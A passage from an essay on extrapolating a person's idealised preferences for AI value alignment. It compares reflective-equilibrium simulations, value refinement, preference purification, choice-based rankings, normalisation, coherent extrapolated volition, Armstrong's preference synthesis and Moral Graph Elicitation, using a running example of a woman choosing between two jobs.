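Now suppose that Ana thinks back over three weeks of her life, and that each week independently has a probability w of making free time seem more important than income. Under the majority rule, her new weight is the probability that at least two of the three weeks do so, which is 3w² − 2w³. Small differences at the start now become large ones:

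| Rounds of reflection | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana starts at 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.470 | 0.433 | 0.352 | 0.100 | 0.002 |
| Ana starts at 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.530 | 0.567 | 0.648 | 0.900 | 0.998 |

Near 0.5, each round multiplies her distance from 0.5 by about 1.5. An investigator who estimates her weight at 0.48, give or take 0.05, can't predict whether she will end up caring only about income or only about free time. If the problem is random measurement error, he can collect more data until he knows which side of 0.5 she starts on. If her weight is indeterminate between 0.4 and 0.6, there is no fact about which side she starts on, and this modest vagueness leaves open which of the two extremes is her idealised preference.

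### When the order of the lessons matters

Two lessons are enough to create path dependence, where the order of learning changes the result. Suppose that hearing about poverty in old age changes Ana's weight from w to 0.5w, and hearing about burnout changes it to 0.5w + 0.5. If she starts at 0.6 and hears about poverty first, her weight falls to 0.3 and then rises to 0.65. If she hears about burnout first, it rises to 0.8 and then falls to 0.4. The order therefore determines whether she takes job A or job B.

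Wherever her weight starts between 0 and 1, it ends above 0.5 if she hears about burnout last and below 0.5 if she hears about poverty last. Measuring her starting weight more accurately therefore wouldn't help. Repeating the lessons doesn't help either, because if she keeps alternating between them, her weight ends up swinging between one third and two thirds.

Bayesian updating, the standard method for revising probabilities, gives the same result whatever order a fixed set of evidence arrives in. Suppose Ana thinks the right weight for her is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.8. Whatever else she has heard, a report about burnout is three times as likely to reach her if 0.8 is right, and a report about poverty is twice as likely to reach her if 0.3 is right. If the burnout report comes first, the odds on 0.8 rise from 1:1 to 3:1, and the poverty report then lowers them to 3:2. If the poverty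 report comes first, the odds fall to 1:2 and then rise to 3:2. Each report multiplies the odds by a fixed number, so their order doesn't affect the result.

This result holds only if Ana gets the same evidence in both orders. If hearing about burnout made her skip the talk on poverty, the order would matter again. Bayesian updating of this kind also assumes that one of the two weights is right and treats the reports as evidence about which one. The philosophers who accepted different general principles after seeing the trolley cases in different orders seem to have reflected more like the version of Ana who gives the most weight to her latest lesson.

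### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

These rules change a number without giving Ana any reasons. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a richer model of the search for reflective equilibrium. The model starts with a list of sentences on some topic and the logical relations between them. A person can accept each sentence, reject it or leave it open, and these choices are her commitments. She also has a theory, which is a consistent set of principles from the same list. The theory's content is everything that follows from those principles.

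A weighted score measures how good her position is:

Z = α_A · A + α_S · S + α_F · F

The three weights add up to 1. On a topic with N sentences, the parts of the score are:

- Account: A = 1 − (D/N)². D counts 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which she has no view.
- Systematicity: S = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of sentences in the theory's content)². A theory scores well if a few principles imply a great deal.
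- Faithfulness: F = 1 − (L/N)². L is the number of initial commitments that she has dropped or reversed.

The agent first looks for the theory that scores best with her current commitments, then for the commitments that score best with that theory. She repeats both steps until neither changes anything. If several options score equally well and her present one isn't among them, she picks one at random. The process always ends, because every change raises the score and there are only finitely many positions. She is in full equilibrium if no other position scores higher and her commitments match the theory's content exactly.

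Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with a trolley example adapted from an article by Judith Jarvis Thomson. The person begins with three judgements:

- A judge must not have an innocent woman framed and executed, even if rioters will otherwise kill five hostages.
- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
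- A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five workmen.

The fourth sentence on the list is the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. It implies the judgements about the judge and the pushing but contradicts the judgement about diverting the trolley. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, she adopts the principle and decides that the bystander must not divert the trolley.

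She could instead reject the principle and keep all three judgements. Since none of them implies another, she then needs all three as principles, and her systematicity falls to 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75. If she adopts the principle, her systematicity is 1, but she has to reverse one judgement, which lowers her faithfulness to 1 − (1/4)² = 0.9375. Account is perfect either way. The last column of the table uses another set of weights that Freivogel tested.

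| Position | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score with weights 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | Score with weights 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the principle | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.994 | 0.9725 |
| Keep the three judgements | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 | 0.975 |

The same person, with the same judgements and arguments, should therefore condemn diverting the trolley under one set of weights and permit it under the other. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the weights belong to the method, vary with the topic or are up to the person. They note that if people may choose the weights freely, the method gives little specific advice. Someone extrapolating Ana's preferences would have to know how much she values simplicity, or decide it for her.

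Even with fixed weights, the same starting point can lead to two results. In another of their examples, a person begins with five judgements. One available principle implies the first three and contradicts the fourth, and another implies the last three and contradicts the second. The two principles do equally well, so she picks one at random, and nothing about her beforehand determines which view she will reach. She at first keeps one of the judgements her principle doesn't cover by treating it as an extra principle, but then drops it because a simpler theory scores higher.

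In the same example, three other starting points, one of them self-contradictory, converge on a single equilibrium. When Beisbart and colleagues tried 500 random starting points, the process reached a position with the highest possible score 95% of the time, and 75% of those positions were full equilibria.

### What Freivogel's simulations found

Freivogel used the model to test a common objection to reflective equilibrium, that people who start from different judgements will end with different, equally justified ones. He randomly generated 13,000 topics, each with seven sentences and five to eight arguments connecting them. Each topic had two random starting points, making 26,000 set-ups.

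Of the 26,000 set-ups, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those led to exactly one. So when reflection succeeded fully, the starting point determined the result 77% of the time. Freivogel sets aside the set-ups that led to no full equilibrium, because critics can hardly blame reflective equilibrium for results that fell short of it. This is reasonable in a debate about justification, but anyone predicting where Ana will end up has to count the failures too, and only 40% of all set-ups led to a single full equilibrium.

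Two people agreed much less often. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each person had exactly one full equilibrium, both people had the same one in 648 (27%).

People can also partly agree. Freivogel calls two sets of commitments compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. Reflection raised the share of compatible pairs from 7% to 31%. It made 27% of the incompatible pairs compatible, but made 17% of the compatible pairs incompatible. Pairs became incompatible when the only theories that covered both people's judgements were so unsystematic that each person chose a simpler one.

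The increase in compatible pairs from 7% to 31% probably exaggerates how far people moved towards each other. Freivogel counts a pair as incompatible if either person's commitments contradict themselves, and many of the random starting points did. Full equilibria never contain contradictions, so some pairs became compatible because one person had removed the contradictions from her own views. His measure of similarity, which compares two people sentence by sentence, is less prone to this problem. It runs from 0, for people who contradict each other on everything, to 1, for people with identical commitments. Average similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57.

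Pairs of starting points that were more alike tended to end up more alike. This bears on measurement error, because the two starting points could be two investigators' reports of the same person's commitments. On average, then, an investigator who gets Ana's commitments nearly right should get her equilibrium nearly right. In this respect the model behaves more like the halving rule than the majority rule, though in particular cases a small error could still lead to a very different equilibrium.

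Freivogel tested whether "anything goes" by trying every possible starting point on 30 topics. A person can accept, reject or leave open each of seven sentences, which gives 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 starting points per topic, excluding the one with no commitments, and 65,580 set-ups in total. On a typical topic, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria among them.

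Those 22 still disagreed about every sentence on all 30 topics, with each sentence accepted in some equilibrium and rejected in another. Equilibria reached from a single starting point disagreed this completely in only 8 of 30,879 cases. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium allows several justified views but not just any view. He adds that people who discover such deep disagreements should treat them as a reason to reflect further, which the simulated people can't do because they never meet.

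The results also vary with the weights in the score:

| Weights for account, systematicity, faithfulness | One start leads to one result | Two starts lead to the same result | Compatible pairs, before and after | Typical number of end points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18%, 57% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7%, 31% | 22 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13%, 23% | 55 |

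People agree most when they give the most weight to systematicity. Freivogel thinks this is because simple theories with many consequences are scarce, so people who insist on them have fewer theories to settle on. He regards this as an important part of the reply to critics of reflective equilibrium, who often overlook it. But then much of the agreement comes from a preference for simple theories, and Carlsmith doubted that we have the same reason to prefer simplicity in ethics as in physics. If Ana doesn't care whether her values are simple, the extra agreement is weak evidence about what she would want.

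Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the original model and three variants across a much wider range of settings. They found that how reliably the models produce consistent views and full equilibria depends crucially on details such as the number of sentences and the weights, so they drew no general conclusion about how well the variants perform. They also found shortcomings in the original measure of systematicity, which gives a perfect score to any theory with a single principle, even if that principle implies nothing except itself.

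Freivogel's broad findings hold under the different weights in the table, but his percentages describe small random topics, not people. A realistic problem could easily involve more than 100 sentences, and 100 sentences allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ positions. He expects more ties in problems of that size, which would make a unique result less likely.

### Simulated people who diverge

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) simulates people who consider one case at a time, as philosophers do when someone thinks of a new trolley problem. Each case is a list of five yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the maximum number of features by which another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the principle. Some cases come with an intuition that the person should accept or reject them.

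If a person has no intuition about a case, she follows her principle. If her intuition and her principle conflict, she can change the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the decision. She never reverses a decision to accept or reject a case. These rules guarantee that everyone eventually reaches an equilibrium.

A small example shows how people who start with the same preferences can end up with different ones. Suppose Ana describes jobs by four features: whether they are permanent, leave her evenings free, involve a team and require travel. Her central case is a permanent job with free evenings, a team and no travel, and she accepts any job that differs from it in at most one feature. She then hears of a temporary job with free evenings, a team and travel, which appeals to her but differs from the central case in two features. She can accept it if she changes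 her central case, either by making it temporary or by adding travel. The two revised principles disagree about six of the 16 possible jobs, and if she now accepts one of those six, she can't go back.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the model with groups of ten people. Groups whose members had little in common usually reached close to ten different equilibria. On average, groups that started with different principles did worse even in their best conditions than groups that started with the same principle did in their worst.

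But people who shared a principle still drifted apart. They drifted further when they had intuitions about more of the cases, because each conflict between an intuition and a principle was another chance to respond differently. Groups stayed close only when their members also considered the cases in the same order, ranked the features in the same way and tended to handle conflicts alike. Even then, members could diverge, because someone who usually changes the central case will occasionally do something else.

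The researchers also tried intuitions that followed a pattern, such as favouring only cases with a certain feature. The pattern helped groups agree when their members had few intuitions, but made no discernible difference once members had intuitions about more than roughly a tenth of the cases.

People who mostly adjusted their tolerance agreed more often than people who mostly changed their central case, partly because there were only a few tolerance levels to choose from. But some of them became so strict that they rejected every case, including their own central case, and a group that agreed on this would have reached a result that none of its members wanted.

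### Why the two models disagree

Baumgaertner and Lassiter warn against comparing their model directly with that of Beisbart and colleagues, because the two represent different kinds of reflection. We can still see which of the models' design choices make agreement easier or harder.

The agents in Freivogel's simulations know every sentence and argument from the start, so the order of the arguments has no effect. At each step they compare all possible theories, or all possible sets of commitments, and choose the best, picking at random only when there is a tie. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents meet cases one by one and may handle each conflict in several ways, so agents who begin with identical views can have different histories.

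Early decisions also last longer in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, where a person who accepts a case early on has to choose every later principle to fit it. In the model by Beisbart and colleagues, she can give up any commitment if the gain in account or systematicity outweighs the loss of faithfulness.

In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, one principle is better than another only if it fits the person's decisions better, so simplicity has no role. With five features, there are 128 possible principles, excluding those that cover everything or nothing. People in Freivogel's model get a higher score for simple theories, which draws them towards fewer end points.

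The studies also measure agreement differently. Freivogel gives credit for partial agreement between two people, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter mainly count how many different equilibria ten people reach. The results are closer on exact agreement, since only 27% of Freivogel's pairs reached the same equilibrium and he expects larger groups to do worse. But crediting partial agreement doesn't explain the whole difference in results, because Baumgaertner and Lassiter also looked for near misses and found that people's principles more often than not had no substantial overlap.

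Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that real people should find agreement even harder, because the model makes it unrealistically easy for each person to reach an equilibrium. But one simplification that helps each person do so, the ban on reversing decisions, may also keep people apart by preserving their early differences. Real people can change their minds about old cases, which might bring them back together. Baumgaertner and Lassiter acknowledge a trade-off of this kind between ensuring that each person reaches an equilibrium and making it likely that they all reach the same one.

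Neither model includes communication between people. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that communication would produce agreement much faster, and they compare it to judges following earlier rulings. It might well, but the auctions over the unpleasant noise showed that a group can settle on a shared answer that reflects only where the group began.

Ana's reflection would combine features of both models. She will have experiences one at a time over many years, so their order may matter, but she can look back and reject a judgement she made at 25. If her reflection is more like Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, even an investigator who knows her starting preferences perfectly can't predict a single result without knowing which cases she will meet first and how she handles conflict.

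### The expected benefit of refining one's values

Reflection may be worth the trouble even if nobody can predict where it leads. In 1967, I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, free information about the world can't lower a rational person's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a similar result for people who are unsure of their own values.

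They model refinement as drawing a new distinction within an option. Someone takes an option A, which she currently values at U₀(A), and distinguishes two ways of carrying it out. After thinking about them, she will assign them values u₁ and u₂, which she can't yet predict. Let q be the probability she will then give to carrying out A in the first way. The theorem has two main conditions:

- Her current value for A equals the value she expects it to have after refinement: U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂].
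- She thinks there is some chance that u₁ and u₂ will differ.

If A is her best current option, the expected value of her best option after refinement is strictly higher than U₀(A). The proof uses the fact that the larger of two different numbers is greater than any average that gives weight to both.

Suppose Ana's weight on free time is 0.5, so each job is worth 6 to her. She realises she could do job B at the head office or at a local branch, and she is equally likely to do either if she doesn't think about it. She believes there is a 50% chance that both versions are worth 6, and a 50% chance that one is worth 8 and the other 4. The two versions average 6 in either case, but after thinking it over she can choose the better one, so she expects to get 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 7. If her employer decides where she works, she gains nothing from the distinction.

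London and Mohseni also show when to stop refining if each refinement has a fixed cost and the expected gains shrink towards zero. Ana should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the cost. If the expected gains are 1, 0.4, 0.1 and then smaller still, and each refinement costs 0.3, she should refine twice, for an expected net gain of 0.8.

Refinement can remove a dilemma without settling how to weigh the values in conflict. If Ana discovers that she could do job B from home, with 9 units of free time and 8 of income, she should prefer that version to job A whatever her w is, even if w is indeterminate. London and Mohseni prove that such a discovery has a positive, though possibly tiny, probability, but only by assuming that Ana already gives some probability to a range of outcomes in which it happens.

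Their results also cover people with different values. An arborist and a baker both want a rare orange and at first see only a contest over how to divide it. On reflection, the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have what they want. London and Mohseni show that, in a standard model of bargaining, both sides expect to gain from drawing such distinctions if they might turn out to value the parts differently. Members of the parliament of possible Anas could draw similar distinctions when they trade votes.

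It is less clear whether all this presupposes a determinate refined value. London and Mohseni begin with an ideal person who has considered every possible distinction and has a fully specified utility function. They treat an ordinary person's utilities as a coarse part of that function, which suggests that Ana's refined values already exist and she only has to find them.

The proof of the main theorem assumes that Ana finishes each refinement with definite numbers, and that her current valuation matches the average of the numbers she expects. It doesn't depend on this ideal person, and the numbers could differ if she repeated the process. Suppose she has no real preference between the head office and the branch, and a passing mood will lead her to value one at 8 and the other at 4. She still expects to end up with an option worth 7 by her later standards. The theorem therefore gives her a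 reason to refine her values whether she would be discovering or constructing them, so it can't show which she would be doing.

The condition about expected values also rules out predictable changes. Suppose Ana's weight w is 0.6 and she knows that reflection will follow the halving rule to 0.4. Job A is worth 4 + 4w, so she values it at 6.4 now but expects to value it at 5.6 later, so the condition fails. London and Mohseni say their results concern people who specify more precisely what they already endorse, and they set aside experiences that transform preferences. The altruist who knows the novel will make her an egoist expects to value selfish choices more after reading it, so the theorem gives her no reason to read it.

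## Methods for extrapolating from an uncertain starting point

Suppose an investigator questions Ana twice, starting once with a high figure and once with a low one. Her answers imply weights on free time of 0.6 and 0.44, which favour different jobs, and both employers want a reply by Friday. The investigator can try to estimate how much the opening figures distorted her answers, advise her only where both answers agree, or average them.

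Economists have tried the first two approaches on real choices. Most of the more ambitious proposals, including coherent extrapolated volition, exist only on paper.

### Subtracting the biases

Economists call the first approach preference purification. The investigator models how people's choices differ from their preferences, estimates the size of the difference and corrects for it.

Take the traveller whose answer about a 75% chance of Cardiff put Bangkok at 0.75, on a scale from Amsterdam at 0 to Cardiff at 1. But people tend to underweight fairly high probabilities. On Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's estimates from 1992, a typical person treats a 75% chance of a gain as if it were about 57%, which would put Bangkok at 0.57. People also mind losses more than they welcome equal gains, by a factor of about 2.25 on the same estimates. If the traveller thought of Bangkok as already hers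 and of Amsterdam as a loss, correcting for both effects gives

0.568 / (0.568 + 2.25 × 0.294) ≈ 0.46

where 0.294 is the weight a typical person gives to a 25% chance of a loss. Now offer her a fair coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, which is worth 0.5. On the first two figures she should prefer Bangkok, and on the third she should prefer the toss. The advice depends on whether minding losses is a bias or part of what she wants.

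Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed corrections of this kind in 2001. In their experiment, the corrections removed a discrepancy between two standard methods of measuring utility that ought to agree. This is good evidence that they had modelled the two methods well, but it doesn't show that the participants would disown their dislike of losses.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden, 2016) criticizes the whole approach for assuming that each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, which a faulty psychological shell distorts. Economists haven't shown that such an agent exists or explained how it would form its preferences. A cafeteria customer might take cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the display. Even with complete information, unlimited powers of reasoning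 and perfect self-control, he might still want whichever is at the front, because nothing he has learned about cake or fruit gives him a reason to prefer one. In that case, the display isn't causing an error in his reasoning that economists could correct for.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct people's choices without believing in an inner agent, provided the corrected preferences are better evidence of what is good for those people. Muehlhauser and Williamson use the ideal self as a witness in a similar way, and both approaches require a fact about the person's good for the evidence to match. In his later work, the economist Douglas Bernheim proposes a narrower rule, which corrects only choices in which people misunderstand their options. This rule would correct the choice of the man with the petrol, but not the cafeteria customer's choice or the traveller's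 dislike of losses.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) add in *Full-Stack Alignment* that any such correction relies on standards that a ranking of options can't supply. Someone has to define full information and decide which conditions disqualify a choice. They also point out that these corrections only rule choices out. An investigator can discard the choices Ana made under pressure and still know little about what she values.

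Purification works best for measurement error, when somebody has measured the bias separately. It can handle underdetermination only by assuming a model of the bias, since any behaviour fits some combination of goals and mistakes and the data can't show which is right. With indeterminacy it can mislead. In the experiment with the unpleasant noise, people who saw no anchor asked for 44 cents on average, but asking without an anchor is one more way of asking, so that figure can't be assumed to be the undistorted price. If Ana has no settled rate between hours and dollars, the investigator's formula will still give an exact figure, which will look like a fact about her preferences.

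### Ranking only where choices agree

Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), rank options directly from a person's choices instead of looking for the preference behind inconsistent ones. They describe each choice by the available options and the frame, which is psychologists' term for conditions such as the order of the options or the default. One option is unambiguously chosen over another if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the frame. The economist ranks only those pairs and leaves the rest unranked.

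Suppose Ana also has an offer of job E, with 3 units of free time and 3 of income. It is worth 3 to her at every weight, while A and B are each worth at least 4. So whatever weight she chooses by, she never takes E when A or B is available, and the investigator can tell her to turn it down. The choice between A and B stays open because she picks A after hearing the high figure and B after hearing the low one. The method also gives ranges for prices. If someone would ask 40 cents for hearing the noise after a low anchor and 60 cents after a high one, 70 cents clearly compensates them and 30 cents clearly doesn't, but the method doesn't settle whether 50 cents would.

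The relation can't be circular, even when a person's choices are. Francene picks New York over San Francisco, San Francisco over Los Angeles and Los Angeles over New York. If she is then offered all three and picks, say, San Francisco, she has chosen it with New York available. New York is therefore no longer unambiguously chosen over San Francisco, which breaks the circle and leaves San Francisco as the only city that no other city beats. But this result depends entirely on her fourth choice, which may have been as accidental as the other three.

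Bernheim, Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov applied a version of this method in 2015 to default contributions in American workplace pensions, so it is usable in practice. But a single mistake can remove a ranking. If Ana once accepted job E over job A because she misread a 3 as an 8, the investigator can no longer say that A is better for her than E. More data makes this worse, because when choices are partly random, as most statistical models assume, a person who chooses often enough will eventually pick almost everything over almost everything else, leaving no rankings. Ordinary measurement error is therefore difficult for this method to handle, although it is the easiest of the three troubles for other methods.

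So the economist has to discard some choices. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before crossing the road and step in front of traffic coming from the right, even though they don't want to be hit. Their method allows an economist to drop choices when there is evidence that the person misperceived the options, which brings back a modest form of purification. An error that occurs in every frame is harder to catch. If Ana always overestimates the free time that jobs like B will leave her, her choices will agree across frames, and an economist using this method will count her mistake as a preference.

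The method suits indeterminacy much better because it doesn't require inventing an answer to the question of A or B, but it therefore leaves her question unanswered. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes a stricter, related rule that Micah Carroll and colleagues devised for AI systems that may change what people want. It approves a course of action only if that action does at least as well as inaction under every reward function being considered. Inaction always passes, so a system that followed the rule would probably often do nothing. Bernheim and Rangel's method doesn't favour inaction in this way. It would let Ana take either job, whereas doing nothing would lose her both.

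### Averaging over candidate preferences

An investigator who wants a definite answer can average over the candidate preferences, weighting each by its probability. When Ana's candidate weights were 0.3 and 0.8, doubling the numbers under one of them reversed the advice. That may look like a philosopher's trick, but the same reversal occurs with units that anyone might choose. Job A offers four more units of free time than job B, or 12 hours a week, and four fewer units of income, or $20,000 a year. We can express the advantage of A over B in money or in hours:

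| Advantage of job A over job B | If her weight is 0.3 | If her weight is 0.8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In money, per year | −$11,429 | +$60,000 | +$24,286 |
| In free time, per week | −16 hours | +9 hours | −3.5 hours |

Valuing everything in money favors A, and valuing everything in hours favors B, even though both rows describe the same two candidate preferences. The money scale magnifies the case in which she cares little about money, and the time scale does the same for time.

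Theorists have proposed normalisation rules to set the scale without favouring a unit. The simplest scores each candidate's worst option 0 and its best option 1. If the list contains only A and B, each job scores 0 under one weight and 1 under the other, so they tie. But the result depends on which other jobs are on the list. Suppose the list also includes job F, which offers no free time and 7 units of income and is therefore worse than B in both respects.

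| Jobs on the list | Average score of A | Average score of B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, B and E | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| A, B and F | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Ana would never take E or F, yet adding E to the list makes A the winner and adding F makes B the winner. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defend a more sophisticated rule, which equalises the variance of each candidate's scores. It gives the same three results if we count every job on the list equally.

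Both rules give every candidate equal stakes, which is sometimes implausible. At a weight of 0.49, Ana would hardly care which job she took, while at 0.9 she would care a great deal. If those were the two candidates and A and B were the only jobs, both rules would still produce a tie. Equal stakes make more sense as a principle of fairness, for instance among members of the parliament of possible Anas, than as a description of one woman whose weight the investigator doesn't know.

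Averaging treats uncertainty about a preference like uncertainty about the weather, which is reasonable for measurement error once someone has justified the scale. Underdetermination is harder because the evidence doesn't determine how probable each candidate is. In the worst case, two candidates are exact opposites, and if they have the same probability and scale, their values cancel and every option scores zero. If Ana's weight is indeterminate, there is no true weight for the probabilities to describe. The numbers then set how much influence each candidate gets, and somebody has to choose them.

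### Coherent extrapolated volition

Averaging over candidate preferences selects an option even when the candidates have little in common. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) instead proposes that an AI system should hold back when an extrapolation is too uncertain. The system would aim for what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. It would act only where the extrapolation converges and people's wishes support one another. People's wishes would also govern how the system extrapolated and how it interpreted the result.

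Yudkowsky illustrates extrapolation toward the people we wish we were with Fred, who decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts others. In fact Fred hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. Yudkowsky extrapolates that hope, finds that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, and leaves the killing out of what Fred wants. Few readers will object to this result, but it depends on Fred's ideals being better than his impulses. If a man admired ruthlessness, the same procedure might remove his pity.

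Three quantities describe how uncertain an extrapolation is:

- **Spread** is high when the result is unpredictable. You might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can foresee.
- **Muddle** measures self-contradiction. If you got the banana you wouldn't want it, and if you didn't get it you would complain.
- **Distance** measures how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now, and whether firm steps lead to it. At a short distance you would readily agree. At a medium distance you would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance you would find the result incomprehensible.

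Muddle, distance and spread each correspond to a difficulty that other writers found separately. Bykvist's person, who will prefer to be single if she marries and married if she stays single, is a clear case of muddle. The seventh Armstrong, who is ready to destroy the objects he values, is an example of distance because he is so far from the first. A simulated Ana who starts near 0.5 under the majority rule has a very wide spread, since she ends up caring either only about income or only about free time.

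But spread combines kinds of uncertainty that call for different treatment. Yudkowsky counts an outcome as unpredictable if it depends on quantum chance, on facts that exist but nobody knows, or on a calculation too long to carry out. An investigator who learns that Ana prefers job A in half of her possible futures still doesn't know whether to collect more data or accept that there is nothing more to find.

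In the system, all three quantities weaken the case for doing something on a person's behalf much faster than they weaken the case for preventing something. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If spread and muddle are too great, a young system should leave the question pending and call a programmer, or shut down in a controlled way, instead of guessing.

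This caution is sensible when acting and refraining are clearly different, but often they aren't. If a patient is on a ventilator, a relative could describe either continuing or stopping the treatment as the intervention, and the rule would favour opposite decisions under the two descriptions. Yudkowsky separately advises that human helpers should normally do only what their friend would readily agree to, because people forecast badly and like running other people's lives. This is good advice for helping Fred, who can say whether he agrees, but it is less useful when the person is unconscious.

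Combining people's volitions raises the problem of scale again. Yudkowsky doesn't want a simple vote, and thinks a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one of 60%. To apply this, a system would need some way to compare the strength of preferences across people. The proposal also lets people's wishes decide how to extrapolate their wishes, which opens it to Carlsmith's charge of circularity. Yudkowsky called the three quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them. They are good warning signs, but he gave no formulas for them, no thresholds for acting on them, and no experiments.

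### Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences

Armstrong wants to assemble a utility function from the preferences people have at about the present moment, contradictions included, rather than from what they would want after becoming much wiser. Since behaviour alone can't identify those preferences, he looks in people's mental models for partial preferences. A partial preference is a comparison in which someone imagines changing one thing and holding the rest fixed, such as wishing she were rich rather than poor. The comparison counts only if she would make it in a reasonable situation, which may be hypothetical but mustn't involve anything like drugs or brain surgery, since with enough interference a person will endorse almost anything.

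The next step is to extend these fragments to cover more situations, weight them by how strongly the person holds them, and combine them. Preferences about preferences can change the weights. Harriet's wish to be free of her spite would reduce the weight given to the spite, and a strong enough wish could reduce it to zero.

Armstrong combines preferences in two ways. He adds ordinary preferences about the world, such as Ana's preferences for free time and income. For preferences that form part of a person's identity, he uses a smooth minimum, a softened version of the rule that an outcome is only as good as the preference it satisfies least. The choice of method can change which job ranks highest. Under addition, a job with 5 units of free time and 5 of income is worth 5 at every weight. A beats it when w is above 0.25 and B beats it when w is below 0.75, so at least one of them always does.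 Under a plain minimum, the balanced job still scores 5, but it beats both A and B, which score 4 each. An investigator could know exactly how strongly Ana feels about time and money and still give her the wrong advice by combining her preferences in the wrong way.

He admits that some of these choices are arbitrary. Strong preferences about the method can alter it, but it needs an initial design, and he expects different initial designs to lead to different utility functions. He hopes that all of them will be adequate, and thinks a search for the best one could be dangerous if it sacrificed real preferences for elegance. This may be the right attitude in Ana's case. If A and B would both give her a decent life, it isn't a serious problem that two reasonable designs give different answers about them.

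Readers asked Armstrong about people whose preferences about how to settle their values seem terrible. He answered that he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. The designer then has to decide whose higher-order wishes to trust, which is a large value judgement to make on someone else's behalf. Another reader observed that once a designer has fixed the procedure and the model of the person, no further "actual preferences" remain to check the result against. That seems correct if the preferences are indeterminate, but if they are merely hidden, they still exist to check against, and the method needs a way to find them.

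In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applies the procedure to a simple invented agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences. The exercise made him suspect there is a cleaner way to combine the preferences. He hasn't tested the procedure on people, and he warns that they may object to their own utility functions whatever those contain, because people are contrary.

Merging several people's results is a further problem. *Combining individual preference utility functions* gives as the obvious method weighting each utility function by its intensity and maximising the sum. But many preferences concern other people's lives. If someone wants strangers to share her religion, a simple sum would count that wish alongside the strangers' own wishes about their lives.

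### Asking for reasons

All these methods work with rankings or scores, which Edelman and colleagues think leave out the most useful information. Someone who puts her career before her relationships produces the same ranking whether she is ambitious or giving in to her family. The researchers propose thick models of value, which restrict what can count as a value and record how values justify and support one another, without prescribing which values people should hold.

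Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, uses a language model to interview people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to in order to choose well. Some people who had wanted to quote the Bible to her ended up focusing on whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone who moves from one such value to another in that situation becomes wiser. An algorithm uses these judgements to find the values that the group considers wisest.

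The method was tried with a representative sample of Americans, and 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win, which is impressive for a question about abortion. This is evidence that people will accept the result, but weaker evidence that they held those values before the interview, because an interviewer's follow-up questions could anchor their answers.

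Klingefjord and colleagues count something as a value only if it isn't merely a means to something else, so income would probably drop off Ana's list and the interviewer would ask what she wants the money for. Suppose she wants both the money and the free evenings so that she can look after her sister. She can then ask which job would let her do that better, and much of the answer is a matter of fact. An investigator who only estimated w would not have learned that she wants both for the same reason. But the method also restricts what can count as one of Ana's values, because it admits only what is part of living well. If she simply likes being rich, that may not qualify.

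Thick models could also help distinguish growth from manipulation. Edelman and colleagues suggest counting a change as an improvement if the new value corrects an omission in the old one or settles a conflict between two. For example, respect for the person one is talking to might explain when honesty should give way to tact. This test is more definite than approval at every step, but someone must still judge what was missing, and a reader of the egoist novel could say that her altruism had omitted her own interests. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as mostly theoretical so far, with few working examples.

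### Endorsement at the end of the process

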